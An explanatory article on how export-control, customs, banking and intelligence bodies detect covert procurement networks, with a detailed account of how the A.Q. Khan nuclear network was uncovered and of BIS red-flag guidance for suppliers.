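# How covert procurement networks are detected in nonproliferation and sanctions enforcement

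## What is a covert procurement network, and who tries to find it?

A covert procurement network is a group of people and companies that buys goods for someone who could not buy them openly, usually a state under embargo or a weapons program inside one. Governments try to block such purchases with export controls, which require sellers to get a license before certain goods leave the country, and with sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular states, companies or people. Licensing officials, customs officers, bankers, intelligence services and a few private researchers try to work out which ordinary-looking customers are buying for someone else.

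Boureston and Russell (2009), in *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation*, trace covert nuclear procurement to the 1940s and argue that none of the nine nuclear-armed states developed its weapons without people, information or equipment from elsewhere. Sometimes an ally helped, but many programs relied on theft and illicit purchases. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020), in *Illicit Trade Networks*, explain that a program needs hundreds if not thousands of specialized items, and a developing country rarely has the money to build an industry for each.

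Many of these items are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or nuclear uses. A flow-forming machine, which shapes metal tubes, can make gas cylinders and pressure cookers, but also missile casings and centrifuge rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders used to enrich uranium. Makers of coated lenses and operators of industrial furnaces routinely buy vacuum pumps, which enrichment plants also need.

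### One pump, from the laboratory to the port

The order that follows is invented, but its steps follow practices that Albright and colleagues describe from real cases.

A laboratory in an embargoed country is working on uranium enrichment and wants a large vacuum pump that no domestic factory makes well. Its engineers send a list that includes the pump to a state procurement office. At this stage only people inside the country know the end user, meaning whoever will finally use the goods, even if someone else orders them. An intelligence service could notice the order if it reads the office's mail or has a source there. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks how states use nuclear material, might find signs of the project if they have access to the laboratory. Companies and banks abroad have no evidence to act on yet.

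The procurement office approaches a trading company in a commercial hub abroad rather than the manufacturer. The trading company has imported printers and air conditioners for local customers for years. It is a front company, which does, or pretends to do, ordinary business in order to hide the real buyer. A shell company does no business and consists of a registration, perhaps with a bank account and a mailing address. Writers do not always distinguish the two (Albright and colleagues remark that a front company may be little more than a postal address), but the difference matters in a background check. Even a fairly cursory check can reveal that a shell has no premises, staff or past trade. The printer importer has all of these, and the pump will be one invoice among several hundred legitimate ones. Its bank and the hub's trade inspectors could notice something if they asked why a dealer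 in office equipment wants a pump half a meter across.

The front company now hires a broker in another country, an intermediary who arranges sales and may never touch the goods. He e-mails an American manufacturer for a quotation, and probably also e-mails one of its foreign subsidiaries and two of its competitors, since he needs only one careless sales office. With the order he sends an end-user statement, which declares who will use the pump, where and for what. It names a glass-coating plant in the country through which the pump will travel. The manufacturer's sales engineers or the licensing officer who reads the application could notice that the plant doesn't need a pump of that size. The broker is hard to supervise. Albright and colleagues describe brokers as people with small companies who move easily between states, and say that trade law has been slow to cover their dual-use business.

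Payment moves separately from the goods. The front company pays the broker, who pays the manufacturer, and the money crosses two borders and passes through at least two banks. The banks' compliance staff can see the names, the amounts and the sender's stated reason for the payment. Some networks split the sum into payments too small for banks to have to report.

The crate then goes to a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others. The forwarder collects the crate, books space on a ship and handles the paperwork. Under US rules, exporters or their agents file shipment data electronically with customs. The carrier issues a bill of lading, a shipping record that names the sender, the receiver and the goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, it also serves as the contract of carriage and the receipt. The forwarder's clerks might notice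 that the receiver is a warehouse and not a glass plant. Customs officers can open the crate, but they still have to recognize what is inside. *Trends in Technology Acquisition*, guidance for exporters from the research center CNS, describes a seller who wrote "power supplies" on packages of controlled electronics, which an average officer could not have told from real power supplies. Inspection sometimes works. In 1981 US officials at Kennedy Airport seized a package of zirconium, a metal with nuclear uses, that was labeled as mountaineering equipment and bound for a Pakistani front company.

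The ship unloads at a port with a free trade zone, where customs checks are light. Moving goods through a third country, called transshipment, is a normal part of world shipping, but it can also hide where the goods are going. In the zone, a clerk replaces the papers, describes the pump as spare parts and books it onward to the embargoed country. This is diversion, which means sending goods to an end user or country other than the one declared. Customs officers at the transit port are the last outsiders with a good chance to notice, provided their law lets them hold goods in transit and something has drawn their attention to this crate.

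Some networks skip half of these steps. Albright and colleagues report that procurement agents increasingly set up a trading company in the supplier's own country. The manufacturer then makes a domestic sale and doesn't have to handle an export, and the agent writes the shipping documents.

### Controlling the goods and controlling the user

Whether the pump needs a license depends on two kinds of rule. The first, a list-based control, applies to the item itself. The US Commerce Control List covers goods that meet technical thresholds. Base's *ECCN 2B231*, an unofficial online copy of one entry, gives the thresholds for large vacuum pumps as an inlet of at least 380 millimeters and a pumping speed of at least 15 cubic meters per second. A pump must meet every criterion in the entry to fall under it. The invented pump, with a 500-millimeter inlet and a speed of 17 cubic meters per second,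 meets them. A separate entry, also in Base, covers bellows-sealed scroll pumps with speeds of only 50 cubic meters per hour or more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a different agency, controls pumps specially designed or prepared for separating uranium isotopes.

An end-user-based control applies to the customer or the purpose, whatever the item. Part 744 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), titled "End-user and End-use Based", restricts nuclear, rocket, and chemical or biological weapons uses. Catch-all rules are also in this category, and they extend licensing to unlisted goods when the seller knows or should know of a forbidden use or user. So is designation, a government's public listing of a person or company as sanctioned or restricted. The naming is a little confusing because designation also uses a list, but it is a list of names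 rather than of goods, like the Commerce Control List.

List-based rules and end-user rules each cover cases the other misses. A buyer who knows the list's thresholds can order three smaller pumps that fall below them, if his engineers can work with those. An end-user rule would still forbid the sale, but only if someone knows who the user is, which the network exists to hide. Designations are also weak because they apply to named parties, and trading companies can easily change their names.

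Experience led governments to use both lists and catch-all controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, published its original guidelines in 1978, with a list of items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's own account, published by the IAEA, explains that it added dual-use goods in 1992 because a state had bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the nuclear list. The group does not name the state, but the description fits Iraq. The group added a catch-all control in 2004.

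The Iraqi purchases also show that an export license is weak evidence that a sale is legitimate. In 1987 an Iraqi front company, Al-Arabi, secretly bought half of H+H Metalform, a young German firm that made flow-forming machines and could not get bank credit. By 1990, according to Boureston and Russell, H+H had supplied about $25 million worth of machine tools and equipment for rocket and missile production. German officials had issued export permits in nearly all cases, partly because H+H declared civilian purposes such as gas cylinders and lamp posts.

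### Who does the looking

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. For detection, the group's most useful practice is probably sharing refusals. A government that refuses a dual-use export notifies the others, which have agreed not to approve such a transfer without consulting it. A broker refused by one country therefore can't simply take the same order to another, at least under the same name. The guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), also call for licensing officials to consider whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the end user.

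In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most dual-use exports and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports are restricted. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers financial sanctions. It publishes the names of people and companies that Americans may not do business with and whose US assets banks must freeze.

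Customs services receive shipping declarations and can stop or open cargo, which few other observers can do. The IAEA uses inspections and accounting, together called safeguards, to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. It does not police trade, so its inspectors are more likely to find a smuggled pump installed at a facility than in transit. Intelligence services intercept messages and recruit sources, and they are the most likely to start from the buyer's end of the supply chain.

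Independent investigators, including journalists and research institutes, work from public material such as court files, company registers and trade data. One of them, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, has occasionally had access to non-public evidence. Albright was an expert witness at the 2016 sentencing of Cheng, a member of a China-centered network that supplied Iran's nuclear and missile programs, and the court let him study the raw evidence, including e-mails and chat records. Cheng had pleaded guilty to six charges and received nine years in prison.

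The system for finding these networks is weak outside the rich exporting countries. The institute scores 200 countries and territories on their trade controls, and in its 2019/2020 edition 150 of them earned less than half the available points. About 120 had no general export controls. The scores are the institute's own judgment, but they fit with the networks' practice of routing orders through places where nobody is likely to ask questions.

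### Why detection is hard

Most of the goods these networks seek are legal to sell to most buyers. Boureston and Russell suggest that "grey market" may describe this trade better than "black market", since some transactions exploit loopholes without breaking the law. A record of a vacuum pump going to a trading company in a port city does not by itself show wrongdoing.

Illicit orders are also rare. Suppose that suppliers receive 100,000 orders for such equipment in a year and 10 come from procurement networks (both figures are invented). A screening method that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the innocent orders would flag about 1,000 innocent orders along with the 9, so investigators would have to check more than a hundred flagged orders, on average, for each real one. Real screening methods may do better or worse, but even a good one leaves investigators with many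 false alarms to check. Buyers can also add to the clutter on purpose, as Pakistan's agents did when they hid critical components in long lists of useless materials.

Each observer also knows only part of the order. In the invented order, the manufacturer knows the broker and the glass plant. The banks know two or three company names and a sum of money. Customs officers at the port of departure see a licensed pump with a plausible destination, and officers at the transit port see a box of spare parts. None of them has a document that names the laboratory. The shape of the network makes this worse. Boureston and Russell cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who contends that nuclear procurement networks have so far all been stars, with the state at the center and each supplier or agent tied to it separately. In a pure star, an arrested agent can describe his own link and perhaps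 the center, but not the other links.

A network can split its orders for the same reason. In 2008 US prosecutors indicted sixteen people and companies over electronics that had allegedly gone to Iran through Dubai and Malaysia, and BIS added 108 names to the Entity List. Albright and colleagues reviewed the indictment and found that most of the Dubai orders had come from four trading companies, among them Mayrow General Trading. All four shared an address and two managers. As of 2020 the institute knew of no one in the case who had faced trial or extradition.

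Governments sometimes learn of covert procurement but fail to stop it, or take years to do so. In the 1980s, German foreign ministry officials passed on US intelligence reports of illegal transfers from the Karlsruhe nuclear research center to Pakistan, but economics ministry officials let the exports continue. The United States reportedly learned of Mayrow in March 2005 and pressed the United Arab Emirates to close it, which took two years.

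However, the people who run these networks are often not very good at it. *Trends in Technology Acquisition* describes Russian and Chinese buyers' methods as generally less sophisticated than one might assume, and often marked by poor tradecraft. The four Dubai companies made the serious mistake of sharing one office, but a US supplier with an order from only one of them had no way to see that.

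## How was the A.Q. Khan network uncovered?

Western governments knew about Abdul Qadeer Khan's procurement network for almost thirty years before they closed it. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built it in the 1970s to equip his country's uranium enrichment plant. From the late 1980s he used many of the same suppliers to sell enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and, according to his later confession, North Korea. The United States and Britain broke the network up in 2003 and 2004. Much of the public account comes from officials who took part or from suspects under questioning, and most of the intelligence files remain secret.

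### The Netherlands, 1972–1985

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) dates Khan's first visit to the enrichment plant at Almelo to his first week in the job. His employers let him go there without clearance. Dutch intelligence soon began to monitor him because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his projects. Even so, in late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate German designs for more advanced centrifuges, and he had 16 unsupervised days with them.

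Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO and a friend of Khan's, also became suspicious when he saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. By his own account, he warned his superiors, who told him to keep quiet. He later lost his job, which he blamed on the warnings. Other cases also began with a tip from someone close to the buyer, but Veerman gave his warning before Khan had a network.

In August 1975 a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, devices that control centrifuge motors. In October FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work. On 15 December he left suddenly for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Despite surveillance, a colleague's warning and the unusual embassy request, the only visible response before he left had been to change his duties.

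US intelligence officials then twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan. According to Laufer, this happened in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the officials wanted to keep monitoring him. Ruud Lubbers, Dutch economics minister in the mid-1970s and later prime minister, said publicly in 2005 that the CIA had asked for restraint. He was in a position to know, but he was recalling events from decades earlier.

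A Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in 1983, in his absence, and sentenced him to four years in prison. Judges overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors didn't try again, since they had no way to serve him with papers in Pakistan or to recover the documents he had taken there.

Surveillance of Khan did not stop him from building the plant. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. A year later, the United States cut off economic and military aid after its intelligence services learned of the new enrichment plant at Kahuta. Once the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, a lack of information was no longer the main obstacle to stopping the program. Washington needed Pakistan as an ally, and according to Laufer no meaningful sanctions followed.

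### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began to order twice as many components as Pakistan's own program needed. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the P-2, which enriches more uranium because its strong maraging steel rotor can spin faster than the P-1's aluminum one. Khan therefore had both spare new parts and old machines to sell. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services apparently missed this change completely because they believed he was buying only for Pakistan. Comparing his orders with the number of centrifuges at Kahuta might have exposed the surplus, but that would have required good figures for both.

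Other clues included technical papers on centrifuge design that Khan's laboratory published from 1987, with details that the United States and European countries would have classified. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006), Albright and Hinderstein suggest that the papers may have served as advertising, and they date Khan's first major sale, to Iran, to 1987. In their earlier article, *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), they write that Western agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran's centrifuge program by the early 1990s but did little to stop it.

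In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, UN inspectors found a memo among the papers at his farm. Iraqi intelligence officers had written it on 6 October 1990 about an intermediary who claimed to speak for Khan. The intermediary offered designs for a nuclear weapon, help with enrichment, and any materials Iraq needed from Western Europe, which he would route through a company Khan owned in Dubai. Iraq's weapon scientists suspected a sting and asked for a sample. They later told inspectors that none had arrived.

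The IAEA had a memo linking Khan to weapon designs, European suppliers and Dubai about eight years before the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer. The memo's authenticity was still in question when the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and according to Laufer, the investigation never settled it.

By the late 1990s, intelligence services also had signs of sales to North Korea. When US officials raised Khan's activities, Pakistan's government denied them, and Albright and Hinderstein write that Washington was unwilling or unable to show enough evidence to change its position. They don't say which, but detailed proof can expose the source that supplied it. Pakistan also had its own reasons to reject the complaints, because Khan ran the program that made its bomb material and was a national hero. Arms Control Association's *Turning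 a Blind Eye Again?* contains critics' charge that US intelligence tracked Khan for more than two decades while policymakers made little attempt to break up his network, because they preferred the short-term gains of good relations with Pakistan.

### Inside the network, 2000–2003

The intelligence improved greatly around 2000. That year, according to The Washington Times (2004), US agencies put Khan under secret electronic surveillance. By April, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had partial information that enrichment equipment was going to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and evidence linking the trade to Khan. By March 2002 the committee had concluded that he was running the business through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. In July it judged that his network was central to Libya's entire nuclear weapons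 program.

The officials in charge have described their methods in broad terms. In February 2004 President George W. Bush said that operatives had tracked the movements of Khan and his closest partners, watched other members of the network, recorded their conversations and infiltrated its operations. Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* notes that he was presenting this as a victory while intelligence agencies faced scrutiny for failing to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. CIA director George Tenet also said that month, VOA reported, that spies had penetrated the network in daring operations over several years.

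*Case Study*, the Libya chapter in the 2005 report of a presidential commission on US intelligence, concludes that penetrating the network was critical to understanding Libya's nuclear work. The commissioners had less of a stake in the matter, had access to classified material, and criticized the agencies elsewhere in the chapter. They write that the agencies discovered in 2000 that the network was shipping centrifuges to Libya, but they don't explain how the agencies found out.

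James Lawler, a former CIA officer who led operations against the network, gave an Indian news agency an account of infiltration, deception and technical sabotage some two decades after the events. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network* presents his account. He had direct knowledge, but he was describing his own success, and outsiders cannot check the operational details, especially those about the sabotage.

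The best-known insiders are the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers. Friedrich Tinner had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s and arranged for companies in Europe to make centrifuge components. His son Marco owned a company that sold machines to the network's Malaysian factory, where his other son, Urs, worked as a consultant. Urs said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA about parts bound for Libya. *The Tinner Affair*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, lists a December 2010 paper on the CIA's recruitment of all three men, a self-described preliminary assessment. A Swiss court convicted the three in 2012 over their work for the network. The public evidence is good enough to treat them as CIA sources, but it is much weaker on when each began to cooperate and what each supplied. Those questions are harder to answer because the Swiss government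 had ordered the destruction of many of the case files.

### A million parts and no whole centrifuge

Libya was the network's most ambitious customer. It bought 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges in 1997 and parts for about 200 more, and later ordered 10,000 P-2s. A P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished centrifuge plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year.

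The network arranged to make the centrifuges outside Pakistan and divided the work by type of component. Investigators used information found in Libya to identify about half a dozen main workshops. Albright and Hinderstein describe three branches in some detail. Scomi Precision Engineering, in Malaysia, made stationary aluminum parts, about 15 percent of the components by number. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets, partly from imported pieces. Tradefin Engineering, in South Africa, made the equipment that feeds uranium gas into centrifuges and withdraws it, and tried without success to make the steel rotors. The network also bought machine tools and furnaces, mostly from or through Spain and Italy, for a factory in Libya code-named Workshop 1001, which was meant to make more centrifuges and perhaps parts that the other workshops failed to deliver.

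Scomi's managers could learn very little about the final product from their share of the work. The company had about 30 permanent staff and made parts for cars and other machinery. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, offered Scomi an order for what he described as oil and gas components. Tahir was Khan's chief organizer, and US officials said his computer company in Dubai was a front. Scomi bought 300 metric tons of aluminum tubes and bars from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The metal was not a controlled item, so the purchase caused no alarm. The police valued the order at 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the time. Laufer gives $13 million, possibly because somebody confused the currencies.

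Tahir sent Urs Tinner to the factory as its technical consultant. Tinner took back each drawing once the staff had finished the part, and many employees told police that he also erased the drawings on the company's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his personnel file. He had said he was protecting trade secrets, and nobody at Scomi questioned it. The police concluded that he wanted to leave no trace. If he was already working for the CIA, he may have had another use for the drawings, though that is a guess.

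The police then showed photographs of the parts to experts at Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and its nuclear research institute, and even they found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The board replied that such pieces could fit many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could tell which without seeing much more of the assembly. The police had an obvious interest in clearing a Malaysian company, and they argued at length that Scomi had broken no law. But Albright and Hinderstein also thought that Scomi's owners seemed unaware of the network's activities.

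Splitting the shipping route hid the customer in much the same way. Between December 2002 and August 2003, Scomi sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai. The police found no document showing any export by Scomi to Libya, and believed that only Tahir and Tinner knew of the arrangements for sending the goods onward. Other workshops shipped to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and people there repackaged the goods for Libya.

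The network's weak point was the small group that coordinated it. Tahir told the police that the network was loose and had no rigid hierarchy, perhaps to play down his own part. Yet he could name middlemen in Germany, Turkey, Britain and Switzerland and say what each had allegedly supplied. Unlike the agents in Montgomery's star-shaped networks, Tahir knew many of the links, so an agency that managed to eavesdrop on him or recruit someone near him could learn what no supplier knew.

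### The BBC China and Libya's disclosures

British and American officials had delayed shutting down the network to learn more about its members and customers. By early 2003 they thought Libya was getting too close to a working program for them to wait any longer. After Scomi's parts reached Dubai, Tahir sent five containers on to Libya aboard the BBC China, a German-owned ship. In early October the intelligence services, working with German and Italian authorities, diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto.

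Bush later called the tracking of this shipment the key breakthrough. According to CNN (2004), he said the ship's manifest listed the contents as used machine parts. Inside were wooden boxes with Scomi's logo. The Malaysian police list nine kinds of aluminum part, totaling 25,442 pieces, including 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings. The matching numbers suggest sets of parts for one type of machine, but a customs officer would still not have known which machine. The officials at Taranto knew what to look for because others had followed the goods from the factory.

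The seizure of cargo from the BBC China missed Turkish-made centrifuge parts on the same ship. Albright and Hinderstein treat this as a sign that intelligence can be incomplete even in the best cases. Tahir told the Malaysian police that two weeks after the seizure he arranged for more Turkish electrical equipment to go through Dubai, and that it reached Libya without difficulty. The police found this surprising, and used it to suggest that Scomi had received unfair attention. In March 2004 another container from the BBC China reached Libya. The Libyan government reported it to US intelligence and the IAEA, as it was by then cooperating with them.

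Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States before the ship sailed. A CIA and MI6 team visited Libya that autumn, and the seizure gave the two governments proof of an enrichment program that Libya had not yet fully admitted. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. *Case Study* calls the seizure a critical factor, but the commissioners also thought that Libya's slow progress toward a bomb may have influenced the decision. Muammar Gaddafi had also been seeking better relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely for economic reasons. The seizure probably forced Libya to disclose more than it otherwise would have, but it was probably not the only reason the country disarmed.

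The disclosures revealed much that the agencies had been unable to see. Libya showed inspectors its centrifuges, a uranium conversion facility and its supplies of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and gave a credible account of what it had bought. It also handed over documents for an implosion-type nuclear weapon, including drawings for 95 to 97 percent of the design, reportedly in two shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. Albright and Hinderstein say the design was apparently that of a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. The papers did not directly state that they came from Pakistan, but notes on them made fun of Munir Khan, who headed a rival Pakistani weapons program, suggesting that the note-takers worked for A.Q. Khan.

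Pakistan now had to respond. Its government had pushed Khan into retirement in 2001, partly over suspicions about his dealings, but it resisted arresting him. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, recalled telling President Pervez Musharraf in early 2004 that Washington would go public within weeks. Lawler credits an earlier meeting at which Tenet showed Musharraf "absolutely incontrovertible evidence" of Khan's sales, according to Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). Both conversations may have mattered, and Powell and Lawler each emphasize the one their own institution held. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television and claimed he had acted without the government's authority. Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards.

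### The South African containers

Seven months later, South African police arrested Johan Meyer, the head of Tradefin, and found 11 shipping containers packed with the feed and withdrawal equipment Libya would have needed to run its centrifuges together. Meyer admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for an enrichment plant, and his testimony led to further arrests. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer whose South African company was also involved, pleaded guilty in 2007.

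The equipment stayed in South Africa through the seizure of the BBC China, Libya's renunciation and Khan's confession. When Bush and Tenet described the network's exposure in February 2004, a large part of the Libyan plant was still in a workshop there, and officials had not publicly reported it. Intelligence services may have known about Tradefin and not yet told the South Africans, or told them and waited. The Malaysian police had mentioned an attempt to buy pipes in South Africa in their February report, so at least part of the lead was known. On the public evidence, though, penetrating the network had not revealed all of it. A year after the ship's seizure, Albright and Hinderstein still could not say whether investigators had identified all the main workshops, and they raised the possibility that some components had gone to unknown customers.

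### What each method contributed

Human sources and intercepted communications probably did the most to direct the investigation after 2000, though the public record does not show exactly how much each contributed. An unnamed CIA official told The Washington Times that eavesdropping by the National Security Agency had produced the breakthrough in the Libyan talks. The commissioners found that technical intelligence, which includes intercepts and satellite images, made only a limited contribution to assessments of Libya's nuclear program. Both can be true if the intercepts mattered more for the negotiations than for assessing the program.

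The evidence that satellites helped uncover the network is thin. Laufer mentions them once, for the summer of 2001, when American satellites detected missile components being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang. Intelligence services assumed that Pakistan had supplied nuclear technology in exchange, but they had no hard evidence. In spring 2003 the State Department announced sanctions on Khan's laboratory over missile transactions and said it lacked enough evidence to do so over nuclear ones. Popular accounts sometimes say that satellites helped track the ship BBC China. They may have, but the commissioners describe only "innovative collection efforts" and keep the rest classified. Satellites could have tracked the ship only after someone had learned which ship to follow and what was in its containers.

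Interdiction, or stopping goods in transit, supplied physical proof. It depended on earlier knowledge but also produced new evidence, as when the logo on the boxes led investigators to Scomi within weeks. In 1995, inspectors found the Iraqi memo describing Khan's 1990 offer, but without corroboration they could not overcome Pakistan's denials. Libya's papers, however, came with centrifuges that inspectors could examine and officials who could explain them.

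IAEA inspectors found separate evidence in Iran. In February 2003, months before the ship's seizure, they saw Iranian centrifuges and recognized the Dutch design, with some distinctive modifications. This pointed back to the designs Khan had copied in the 1970s. In September the agency's board asked all countries for help with Iran's purchases, a request that Albright and Hinderstein describe as a diplomatic way of addressing Pakistan. In a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*, Khan himself attributed Pakistan's inquiry to evidence that some countries had given to international agencies. But the IAEA found the Iranian program long after the first deliveries, and after an Iranian opposition group had revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. Ordinary inspections covered declared facilities, and Khan's customers did not declare theirs.

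### Success, failure and the price of waiting

John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, called the operation "the closest thing to a perfect intelligence operation", a quote repeated in *The Recruiter’s Recruiter*, The Steady State's podcast with Lawler. The commission was more cautious, judging the work on Libya a success for the most part. The best evidence for this comes from inspectors outside the agencies, who went to Libya and confirmed the earlier reports on centrifuge equipment, uranium hexafluoride and the key people. The agencies were less accurate about what Libya could do with its purchases, and their estimate that it could have a weapon as early as 2007 proved unrealistic.

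Albright and Hinderstein reach a much harsher verdict because they consider the network's whole life and every institution that should have stopped it. Khan bought and sold for more than two decades. They argue that Iran probably could not have developed centrifuge enrichment without his network. Companies in Turkey and South Africa, both members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, could import goods from other members with almost no check on their end use. A successful operation in 2003 doesn't rebut these criticisms, and it gives little indication of how many other networks went undetected.

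The two sides disagree about when to act. Defenders of waiting after 2000 argue that an early raid would have caught a few middlemen and warned the rest while the agencies still knew little about who else was buying. Waiting led the agencies to Scomi and to evidence that Libya could not deny. But it also let deliveries continue. Libya received uranium hexafluoride in 2001 and the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002, when US and British intelligence had already penetrated part of the network, and Scomi's four shipments went to Dubai after that. Even after seizing centrifuges, investigators can never be sure that they have every copy of the drawings. Albright and Hinderstein thought that such files could form the core of another network.

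The earlier decisions in the Netherlands look worse than the delay after 2000. Khan had already taken the centrifuge designs, and years of monitoring did not alert the agencies when he began to sell. Arresting him on one of his visits to Europe might have removed the network's organizer before he had foreign customers, although Pakistan already had the blueprints and might have found somebody else to use them. After 2000, the agencies had sources inside the network and a growing list of shipments and companies, so they could expect to learn enough to justify some delay.

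Albright and Hinderstein suspect that early news of the BBC China's seizure alerted members of the network, some of whom then destroyed evidence. Later investigators relied heavily on people who were willing to talk, and as of 2006 Pakistan had allowed the IAEA to question Khan only in writing.

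## How can a supplier or licensing officer recognize a suspicious order?

Governments wrote catch-all controls to cover sales of unlisted goods, such as the aluminum that Scomi bought. Whether these controls apply depends on what the seller knows, so the legal definition of knowledge matters.

### What counts as knowledge

The three smaller pumps that a buyer might order to stay below the US thresholds would be "EAR99" goods if no other entry on the Commerce Control List covers them. EAR99 is the US label for items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations but not on the list. The manufacturer could normally ship the pumps to a glass plant without a license, but would need one if it knew they were going to an enrichment plant.

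The rule for rockets and drones is just as broad, according to the text in BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* to the electronics maker TE Connectivity. An exporter needs a license for any item he knows will help to design, make, operate or repair rockets or drones in a group of countries that includes China, even if he can't find out the weapon's range. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024), by the trade lawyer Michael Huneke, describes a further rule. Anyone who knows that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur may not take part in the deal in certain ways, including by financing it.

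The definition of knowledge in these rules, which BIS (2024) quotes in its guidance on diversion, covers certainty as well as "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Huneke notes that the definition dates from 1996 and that US anti-bribery law has the same standard, which lets prosecutors punish companies that ignore signs that a middleman will bribe foreign officials.

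The definition gives no percentage. If most flagged orders are innocent, as in the earlier screening example, a single warning sign would rarely make diversion probable. The seller's response to the sign is what matters legally.

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller first considers whether anything about the order is abnormal. If nothing is, he may rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in the export papers without checking them. If he sees a red flag, he has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then reconsider everything he knows. He may ship if the answers explain the red flag. If they don't, BIS tells him to drop the sale or submit the facts to the agency, usually in a license application. If he ships anyway, officials may treat him as having known, even if nobody told him who the buyer was.

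BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing the real destination. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so a manager who never heard about a salesman's suspicions may not have a defense.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation leaves more of the decision to officials. Exporters need a license for an unlisted item if the authorities have told them it may be intended for a forbidden use. Exporters who become aware of such a use themselves must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. Member states may extend the license requirement to exporters who have grounds to suspect such a use.

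### Reading the order

The BIS guidance gives 29 examples of red flags. Some concern whether the purchase makes sense, such as a product that doesn't fit the customer's business. BIS's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Front companies often have this problem because each has one trade history but must buy many different things. But honest trading companies also deal in unrelated goods, and firms sometimes enter new lines of business. In the pump order, the manufacturer wouldn't see the mismatch because it deals with the broker, and the importer of printers stays out of the correspondence.

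An order is more suspicious when the customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance. A technician who installs a pump sees the building and the machines around it, which a covert network wants to hide. Some innocent buyers also decline, because they have their own engineers or think the service costs too much.

Another red flag is a customer who doesn't understand the product's performance but still wants it. Brokers often have little more than a part number and a specification from someone else. The same is true of purchasing clerks in ordinary companies, so the seller learns more by asking to speak to the engineer who will use the equipment, since a real plant can usually provide one.

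An order that names a freight forwarder as the final destination is suspicious because forwarders ship equipment such as vacuum pumps but don't use it. However, a small importer may have goods sent to a forwarder to be combined with cargo from other suppliers. An offer to pay cash for expensive equipment that buyers normally finance is also suspicious because it lets the customer avoid a lender's questions. But new firms without a credit history and buyers in countries where loans are expensive also offer cash. An honest start-up could easily raise both red flags, along with a third for having little business background. Several red flags in one order are therefore weaker evidence than they seem when one innocent explanation could account for all of them.

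BIS also suggests comparing the quantity ordered with what the destination country could use. For example, a seller might receive an order for enough parts to service a hundred pieces of certain military or space equipment when he knows the country has only two. A similar comparison might have exposed Khan's surplus centrifuge parts. The check works well for equipment whose numbers governments publish, but poorly for general industrial goods. An innocent distributor might order the same quantity to stock a whole region.

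In December 2024 BIS added eight red flags, mostly about chipmaking. Several help sellers recognize an old customer under a new name. A supplier should be suspicious if a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List, or if it asks for an item the supplier designed for a customer now on the list. A network can register a new company in days, but it may still need the same engineers and spare parts. These signs can have innocent explanations, since engineers change jobs and companies buy each other's used equipment.

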